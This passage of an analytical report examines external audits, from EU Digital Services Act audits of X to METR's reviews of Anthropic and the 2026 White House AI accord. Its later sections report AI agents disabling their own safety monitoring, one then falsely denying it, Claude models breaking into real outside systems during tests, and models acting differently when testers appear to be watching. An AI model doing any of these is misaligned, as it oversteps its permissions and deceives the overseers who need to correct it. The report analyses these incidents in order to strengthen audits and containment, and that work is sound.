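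Comparisons between platforms can mislead too. Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. Its auditor gave one conclusion per article of the law, and KPMG counted each one as a conclusion on every obligation in that article, so a single failure could count several times.

Terminology also varies. The report that Google (2024) published for YouTube labels partial compliance "negative – except for", which is not one of the three conclusions in the rules. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found that auditors of recommender systems had different expectations of the same requirement and used different terms for it.

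### Risks to society

The gap between the rules and the audits is widest for systemic risks, the DSA's term for risks to things such as fundamental rights, elections and public health. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process, linked each risk to a measure and kept its paperwork in order. These checks provide evidence that controls exist, but little evidence of whether they reduced harm.

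Platforms must assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before they launch it. KPMG recommended that AliExpress adopt a clearer policy on when to do this, as did Deloitte for Booking.com and EY for Google Search. They didn't say that any particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on these obligations. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender systems affected the risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but Albert reports that X never provided it. FTI also criticised X for treating its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. The policy limits the spread of borderline posts but leaves more of them online, so it could also create risks.

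FTI called X's measures ineffective, partly because X didn't measure how well its controls worked. This lack of measurement is a good reason to doubt any claim that the measures worked, but it doesn't show that they failed. FTI could have supported a stronger conclusion by comparing, for instance, how often people saw illegal posts before and after X introduced a measure.

### X's advertising repository

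On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) concerns conduct from August 2023 onwards, a period that overlaps with almost all of FTI's audit period. The table compares the main conclusions.

| Obligation | FTI, 2023–24 | BDO, 2024–25 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deceptive design | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
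| Providing a searchable advertising repository | Positive with comments | No conclusion | Breach |
| Giving researchers access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |
| Assessing how X's systems affect risks to society, and reducing those risks | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |

The repository is a public archive of the advertisements on a platform. Platforms must offer a search tool for people and an application programming interface (API), which lets software request the data directly. FTI concluded that X complied but should improve the search tool. The Commission disagreed for several reasons, some about the law and some about the evidence.

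FTI and the European Commission had much the same evidence about the API. FTI's staff got an error message when they tried to use it, and the Commission later cited that failed test against X. FTI's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the audit rules, which say that comments shouldn't concern compliance itself. X said that a bug had blocked the Commission's attempts and that it had fixed the bug in July 2024, but Commission staff tried again in February 2025 and found that the API still didn't work properly.

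The disagreement over the search tool was mainly legal. Users could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time. FTI recommended searches across several countries as an improvement. The Commission treated the limit as a breach because the law requires "multicriteria queries", which in its view must cover the main categories of information in the repository. The law also requires the repository to include the content of each advertisement. X instead provided a web link, which was no use if the advertiser had deleted the advertisement. FTI found that X met this requirement, but the Commission disagreed.

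The Commission had evidence about the repository's completeness that FTI's conclusion doesn't reflect. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the French institute ISC-PIF, collected 31,362 advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. He drew 250 at random and found 58% of them in the repository. He also checked advertisements from 20 large advertisers. One advertiser was missing entirely. For the other 19, he found 5,768 of 11,045 advertisements, or 52%. Including the missing advertiser lowers the figure to 47%.

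The 151 users may not be typical, but chance can't explain a gap this large. The 95% interval for the random sample runs from about 52% to 64%. If 42% of advertisements were missing, an auditor who looked up ten random advertisements from live feeds in the repository would have had a 99.6% chance of finding at least one missing. An auditor who sampled the repository itself would never find any, just as a sample from a release log can't reveal an unlogged release.

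FTI also recommended limiting the size of a very large file that listed commercial posts. According to the European Commission, the file contained every entry 57 times when X first published it in November 2023. If the duplicates were still there when FTI examined the file, removing them would have shrunk it by about 98%.

X cited FTI's positive conclusion in its defence. The Commission replied that audits inform its work but that it doesn't have to accept their results at face value. The Commission made more use of FTI's description of what went wrong in testing than of its conclusion.

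### Deceptive design and researchers' access

FTI and the European Commission agreed that X had breached the ban on deceptive design, but for different reasons. According to the summary in X's report, FTI objected that X had no established, repeatable process for identifying manipulative design. The Commission objected to one feature, the blue "verified" tick. Twitter had made a serious effort to check the identity of accounts with the tick, whereas X gave it to paying users without meaningful checks.

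FTI criticised the control and the Commission criticised the result, so it is partly a coincidence that they reached the same conclusion. A company could adopt the process that FTI recommended and still keep the tick, or it could have an honest design without any such process.

The Commission and FTI disagreed outright about researchers' access to public data. The Commission objected that X interpreted the eligibility rules too restrictively, gave approved researchers too little data and prohibited them from collecting it independently. FTI reached a positive conclusion but didn't explain why in its summary. The summary covers requests that researchers make through a national regulator, and nobody had made one yet. FTI finished its audit in August 2024, about six weeks after the Commission had sent X preliminary findings on all three breaches.

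### No conclusion during an investigation

BDO reached no conclusion on ten of X's obligations because the Commission was investigating them. This follows guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. According to Albert, the group reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. He suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

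Reaching no conclusion seems the wrong response to the auditors' reasonable worry. The audit rules require more testing when an auditor has reasonable doubts, which outside indications of risk can raise. An open investigation is surely such an indication. BDO could have tried the API or looked up ten advertisements without seeing the Commission's file. Albert adds that investigations and appeals can take years, so declining to reach a conclusion while they continue could suspend independent scrutiny for that long where it matters most.

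Auditors also disagree about how missing conclusions affect the overall opinion. BDO called its overall opinion on X negative, although it reached no negative conclusion on any obligation. KPMG reports that the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because conclusions were missing. Giving no opinion fits the rules better, because they define a negative opinion as one based on at least one negative conclusion.

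The practice also leaves little to compare for TikTok and for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, because their auditors gave no conclusions on systemic risks in the first round. TikTok meanwhile withdrew a programme that rewarded people for using its TikTok Lite app, and the withdrawal became a binding commitment to the Commission. Albert cites the programme as an example of what can happen when a platform launches a feature without first assessing the risks.

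In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings, which the companies can contest, that Meta and TikTok had given researchers inadequate access to public data. In the second round of audits, no auditor gave any platform a negative conclusion on researchers' access, and about a quarter reached no conclusion on access to public data. Meta's and TikTok's auditors therefore either missed or declined to judge a problem that the regulator had evidence of.

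### Missing benchmarks and criticism of the audits

Auditors complain that the law lacks settled benchmarks. BDO warns that different but acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different results, and says it didn't have the benchmarks the Commission used in its investigations. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk partly to the broad and subjective interpretation of the law, and says more guidance is needed.

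For systemic risks, the complaint is justified. Suppose a platform labels 900 of 1,000 false posts about an election. Each labelled post gets 1,000 views, and each unlabelled post gets 100,000. An auditor could report that the platform labelled 90% of the posts, or that 92% of the views were of unlabelled posts. Both measures are defensible, and the law doesn't specify which to use.

The complaint is much weaker for the advertising repository, because anyone can tell without a benchmark that an API returning an error message isn't available. The European Commission also rejects the idea that it must issue guidance before enforcing an obligation, since that would delay enforcement considerably.

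Researchers and civil-society groups think auditors have been too cautious. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially those from recommender systems. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency practices. Albert says the reports describe methods and evidence so vaguely that outsiders can't easily judge the audits.

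He also criticises X for rejecting FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and then replacing FTI with a firm likely to withhold its conclusions. X said that the law was unclear and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. The sequence is suspicious but doesn't prove why X changed auditors. The DSA allows such changes, and other EU audit rules require them periodically to protect independence. AliExpress also changed auditors that year.

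The audits still have some value. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* describes them as more useful on average than the platforms' own risk assessments. FTI's report gave the public an early account of weaknesses at X, including some that the Commission later confirmed.

Guidance can also make a lenient conclusion harder to defend. In July 2025, two weeks after BDO's audit period ended, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. According to KPMG, asking users to state their own age isn't sufficient under the guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, but an auditor who accepts self-declared ages for a later period will have to explain why.

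## Outside reviews of safety controls at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to let outsiders review their safety controls. Most of these reviews depend on voluntary agreements, unlike the audits that EU law requires of large platforms, and the company can limit what the reviewer sees and publishes. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has carried out many of them. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

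METR reached that conclusion by comparing Anthropic's public claims with its private data. Other METR reviews examined only a company's reasoning, and a few tested whether safeguards operated. These differences matter because Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which safeguards had failed in use, and reading a description of the safeguards would not have revealed those failures.

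### Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, it rated the risk from models automating research and development as "very low". In May, METR (2026) agreed with that rating but found the report's evidence inadequate to support it.

Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", but the small sample is a bigger problem. If 20 people answered and all said no, up to about 14% of all staff could still say yes, by the earlier formula for clean samples. Removing one missing answer raises that limit only to 15%. A larger sample would lower the limit, but it wouldn't help if staff misjudge how useful the model is. METR's earlier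 research suggests that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

METR accepted the rating because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted that Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

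The most useful finding in the May review, which required no confidential data, was that Anthropic had considered whether models could take over research completely but not whether they could greatly accelerate it before then. By November, the question of acceleration was the main issue.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different part of Anthropic's next report, published in August. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers don't want. The three METR reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument made sense but could not check the facts it relied on.

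### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

METR had much better access for its November assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

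METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. The limit matters because progress on these tasks, which are easy to score, may not carry over to work with vaguer goals.

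The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The table gives METR's overall judgement and its estimates of how fast the index has grown since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate.

| Basis | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
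| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Scoring earlier models too low can exaggerate how much progress has sped up. In a simplified example, an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the next, so its yearly gain grows from 10 points to 19, a factor of 1.9. If the middle score should have been 113, the gains are 13 and 16 points, a factor of only about 1.2.

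Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks someone who saw only public models could have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. An outsider without access to the unreleased models could not have settled this by reading Anthropic's argument more carefully.

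METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is very uncertain. If Anthropic's research pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than the overall doubling.

### What the August report left out

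In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

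METR's criticism is fair even if the public statement was literally true, because readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was fairly sure that the true figure was below 2. If the central estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, and errors in either direction were equally likely, there was a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would reduce that chance, but surely not to almost zero.

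The difference also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

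Five days after METR published the two documents, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The public could now compare the company's reasons with METR's, though the timing doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

### What Anthropic redacted

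Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The assessment states its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

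This reason is plausible because an account of what speeds up AI research would be very useful to a competitor. It would be a much less plausible reason for redacting evidence that a safeguard had failed. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell which ones were necessary for safety.

Some redactions affect the conclusions that matter most for the future. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they are relying on METR's judgement.

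Readers are relying heavily on METR's judgment, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nobody knows whether a second team would have reached the same conclusions. Anthropic could let another reviewer read the same evidence and publish only its estimate. If the second estimate were 1.3, readers would learn a lot without seeing any of the evidence. Mowshowitz goes further and favours a congressional subpoena of the full report.

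The amount of redaction is a poor guide to a company's openness. Anthropic redacted nothing in the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it could have vetoed or redacted it. But those reviewers had seen only a report, while the November team had seen the data behind one and so had far more confidential material to discuss.

### Tests of the safeguards

METR has also tested some safeguards directly. In March 2026 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned agents. They also found new vulnerabilities.

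These exercises provide better evidence about safeguards than any review of a risk report. They show that weaknesses existed, but not how many are left. Two testers who work separately can estimate the number left by comparing their results. If one finds eight weaknesses, the other finds six, and three of those are the same, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 3, or 16. Together the testers have found 11, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because some weaknesses are hard for anyone to find.

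A safeguard can also stop working without anyone attacking it. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, a program that screens text for dangerous content, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This classifier protected against misuse related to chemical and biological weapons.

Regular test messages could have exposed such a gap much sooner. If 1% of requests bypassed a classifier, and staff sent 300 harmless test messages a month through randomly chosen routes, they would have a 95% chance of finding the gap within a month. An auditor could ask for the dates and results of these tests. If the company had no such records, the auditor would have no basis for concluding that the classifier had operated all year.

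### Cybersecurity tests on the real internet

Anthropic described four more serious failures in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that they had been told were simulations. A configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

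Two safeguards failed here, and the more basic one was the isolation of the tests. An auditor who read the test plan would have learned only that the models were supposed to be in a simulation. Simple evidence could show whether the tests were isolated. Before each test, a program could try to reach an outside address and cancel the test if it connected. A separate team could also record all outgoing traffic.

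The other safeguard was the models' own caution. Ordinary behavioural tests might not have revealed the weakness in this safeguard, because the models encountered real targets while believing, or at least acting as if they believed, that nothing was real. Anthropic could have looked for it by running a properly isolated test, planting clues that the targets were real, and counting how often the models stopped to ask. If the models' records from the real incidents included the evidence they discounted, someone reading them during the tests could also have intervened.

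In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of what had emerged from the cybersecurity tests, according to a news report on Webull, a share-trading platform. Anthropic said that its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but that it chose the more cautious rating because of the uncertainty. This was sensible, because the arguments for the lower rating had not led anyone to expect the incidents.

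### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

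An auditor could have found this weakness before any agent used it by asking who could change the monitoring settings. If the agents could, the design was unsound, however well they had behaved so far. The Dutch Court of Audit asked a similar question about nine government algorithms, and six of the organisations didn't know the answer.

To detect an actual change quickly, OpenAI would need a record that agents can't edit. It could also compare the number of agent actions its computers logged with the number the monitor received. If the computers logged 10,000 actions and the monitor received only 9,400, then 600 went unmonitored, and someone should find out why. Without such a comparison, a monitor that has stopped receiving data looks much the same as one with nothing to report. METR argued in October that companies should treat these tools as critical to security, because AI systems are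 starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

The agent's denial shows why auditors can't rely on asking the system. Under US audit rules, an employee's answer is never enough evidence on its own, and an AI agent's answer deserves no more weight.

### Confirming a 35-second halt

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes tighter controls. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

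Continual testing is better than an annual review, but a long run of tests that find nothing could mean either that the containment is strong or that the testers are bad at finding weaknesses. An outside reviewer could check by secretly adding known weaknesses to a copy of the system. If the models doing the testing found 15 of 20, they would probably miss about a quarter of similar real weaknesses. These models may also share blind spots with the model they are trying to contain, so human experts should design some of the planted weaknesses.

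The halt figure is easier to check because it is a number, but it still needs a precise definition. The outsider would have to know when timing starts, whether the limit applies to every job, and what has to stop. OpenAI's claim covers the model's output, but a program that an agent had already started might keep running after the agent stopped.

The outsider could then order halts on randomly chosen jobs without warning and time them with independent records. If 59 halts all took less than 35 seconds, the outsider could be 95% confident that at least 95% of halts would. Reaching the same confidence for 99% of halts would take 299 trials, all under 35 seconds. The trials should cover different data centres and busy periods, because tests in one data centre on a quiet afternoon would provide little evidence about the rest of the company.

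A random sample also requires a complete list of jobs, because the central system can't stop a job it has no record of. The outsider could check the list against records of which chips were in use. Some trials should involve agents with unfinished tasks, because OpenAI's agents had already weakened one safeguard while doing routine work.

Even a confirmed halt time covers only the last step of a response. If monitors take 20 minutes to notice a problem and staff take ten more to decide what to do, a 35-second halt accounts for about 2% of the total time. A thousand agents that each act once every five seconds would take 360,000 actions before the halt began and about 7,000 during it. To find out how much harm the system could prevent, an outside reviewer would have to stage a realistic incident and time the whole response.

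### Models that recognise who is asking

A model may also treat testers differently from other people, which is a problem for tests of its behaviour. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average. But when the user appeared to work for an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

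Only the user's apparent identity changed, so harder or more suspicious questions can't explain the difference. But a small average effect isn't necessarily reassuring. If a model behaved badly in ten of 1,000 tasks for ordinary users and in none for auditors, the average difference would be one percentage point, yet the auditors would miss all ten cases. An average alone couldn't rule out this pattern, though nothing in the Transluce results suggests that models behave this way.

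Auditors can copy the design by running each test once under their own name and once as an ordinary customer. They would need large samples to detect small differences in rare behaviour. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests from customers and 1.5% from auditors, they would need about 11,000 requests under each identity to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for short questions but expensive for tasks that take an agent hours.

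Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, the computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. Auditors can therefore no longer treat the absence of such remarks as evidence that a model has not recognised the user.

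Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that reviewing random interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, because a sample of real use can show how often a known problem occurs, while artificial tests can look for problems that haven't occurred yet. Anthropic's incidents are a warning about artificial tests, because models may take less care when they think nothing is real.

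### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies to slow the improvement of their models. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. They would have the right to publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

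Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started work under the new terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto the six evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and report their conclusions.

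Chiodo calls Amodei's view of what is needed "extremely naive". He thinks access to documents, however many, is almost useless without access to people. METR's November team interviewed about fifteen staff, which partly meets this objection. He also says an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which six people can hardly provide for a frontier company.

He is more concerned that evaluators with a desk and a badge at a company will befriend its staff over drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

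METR already had close ties to the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks many METR employees would fail the independence rules for accountants. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead investigator of an OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

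METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier companies, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. It raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in the six months to August 2026. AI companies and safety officials say the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to evaluating models. These replies address concerns about money and expertise better than concerns about friendship.

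METR's November findings are some evidence against capture. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and then published conclusions that the company can't have welcomed. But capture would probably take longer than eleven weeks. One way to detect it would be to give the same evidence to a second team that never works in the building. If the embedded team's conclusions became steadily more lenient than the second team's, the company should replace the embedded team. Rotating evaluators every year or two would also help, but the company would lose people who had just learned how it works.

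Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to withhold material in its first proposal has already "lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too strong, because a report that described every weakness in a company's security would help attackers, and METR was able to publish its main conclusions in November despite redactions. Edwards predicts that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The November redactions partly support her prediction, because their stated purpose was to keep information from other developers. An independent person with access to the redacted and unredacted versions could rule on disputes, much as Meta and the Justice Department could take disputes over Guidehouse's information to a judge.

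Evaluators also need somebody to act on what they find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors get their authority from the law, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators, and that OpenAI supports it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that companies should also have to fix the faults that evaluators report, and that evaluators need standards for measuring them.

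The lack of standards may be harder to solve than the lack of authority. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, who says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to be proved wrong, and because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that researchers can develop such methods.

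Her argument applies much more to claims about what a model might do than to claims about particular safeguards. An evaluator has very little to test in the claim that "the risk of catastrophe is low", but six people with employee-like access could check in a few days that no agent can change its own monitoring settings, and they could repeat the check every month.

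## The White House accord and the evidence its auditors would need

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). In the one-page agreement, each company promised, among other things, to have an outsider assess its AI safety controls. Earlier outside reviews, such as METR's, depended on each company's own arrangements. The accord applies the same promise to all six companies, though it is still voluntary. In December the companies agreed to a schedule under which they are to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for having standards for the auditors to apply.

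### What the six companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on a set of dates, which *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) gives.

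| Commitment | What each company promised in September | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
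| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls operate as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive the teams' and auditors' reports, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord contains no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law over time might make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump told reporters it was very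 hard for anybody to get into such complex models, although the accord he had just signed depends on outsiders doing something close to that.

A company that publicly claimed to have hired an auditor when it hadn't could still get into legal trouble, because US consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims. But Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law.

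Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". This tests operating effectiveness, so a badly designed control can pass, as the hiring vendor's drift monitor could. Yet according to the accord, the four layers will give the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended", which is a much bigger claim than one about the controls.

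### Hiring the auditor before writing the standards

Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can't accept an assurance engagement without suitable criteria. An accounting firm that a company hires on 31 December could do preparatory work in January or find another benchmark, but it couldn't properly agree to judge the company against standards that don't exist.

The companies that signed the accord will presumably write their "minimum internal standards" themselves. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits them to having these standards in place, and the quoted passages mention no outside author. The accord also has the companies meet regularly to draw up standards and best practices. This gives the audited companies the same influence over the standards that suppliers have over control objectives in ISAE 3402.

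The wording of a standard could matter more than the choice of auditor. To prevent models from entering outside systems, a company could adopt the standard "staff review the configuration of each test environment every year" or the standard "no test environment can open a connection to any address outside an approved list". A company could meet the first standard and still have an incident like the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The second is much harder to meet, and an auditor could test it in an afternoon.

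Readers won't be able to compare the six opinions if each company writes its own standards. Joint standards would make the opinions comparable but may be set at a level the least prepared company can meet. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which would make joint drafting easier. Faisal adds that the companies have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards.

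The board committees will probably start with little to review. They aim to meet by 31 January, the day the standards are due, to check compliance with the accord. An auditor who wanted six months of evidence under the new standards couldn't report before the end of July 2027.

Hiring the auditor early can help, because auditors who read a draft standard can point out that it is untestable while that is easier to fix. But they should only comment on the draft, because an auditor who writes the standards will later have to judge its own work.

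The December statement creates another risk of this kind. In September the outsider's job was to assess the controls, but the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". If the auditor's staff watch the models day to day, they become one of the controls, and somebody else would need to audit them. The wording may just be imprecise, and the contracts should make the auditor's role clear.

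### Qualifications, independence, scope and publication

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026). She points out that two developers could both keep their promise with assessments of very different rigour. One could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks, and customers might still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

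Schellman sells this kind of work, as the article discloses. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. These requirements are sensible, but an established audit firm could meet them far more easily than a new research group. She also praises the AICPA's joint offering with AIUC, a company that Schellman works with. Anyone can confirm the gap she describes by reading the accord, but Schellman's commercial interests are a reason to be more careful about her proposed solutions, especially if accreditation rules excluded the people best at attacking models.

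Desai says the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The accord's phrase "external auditor or evaluator" would let a company hire only one of the two.

The accord also does not define independence for the board committee. Independence is hardest to secure where one person controls the votes that elect the directors, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. A committee member who wanted to delay a model over the founder's objections would know that the founder could deny them another term.

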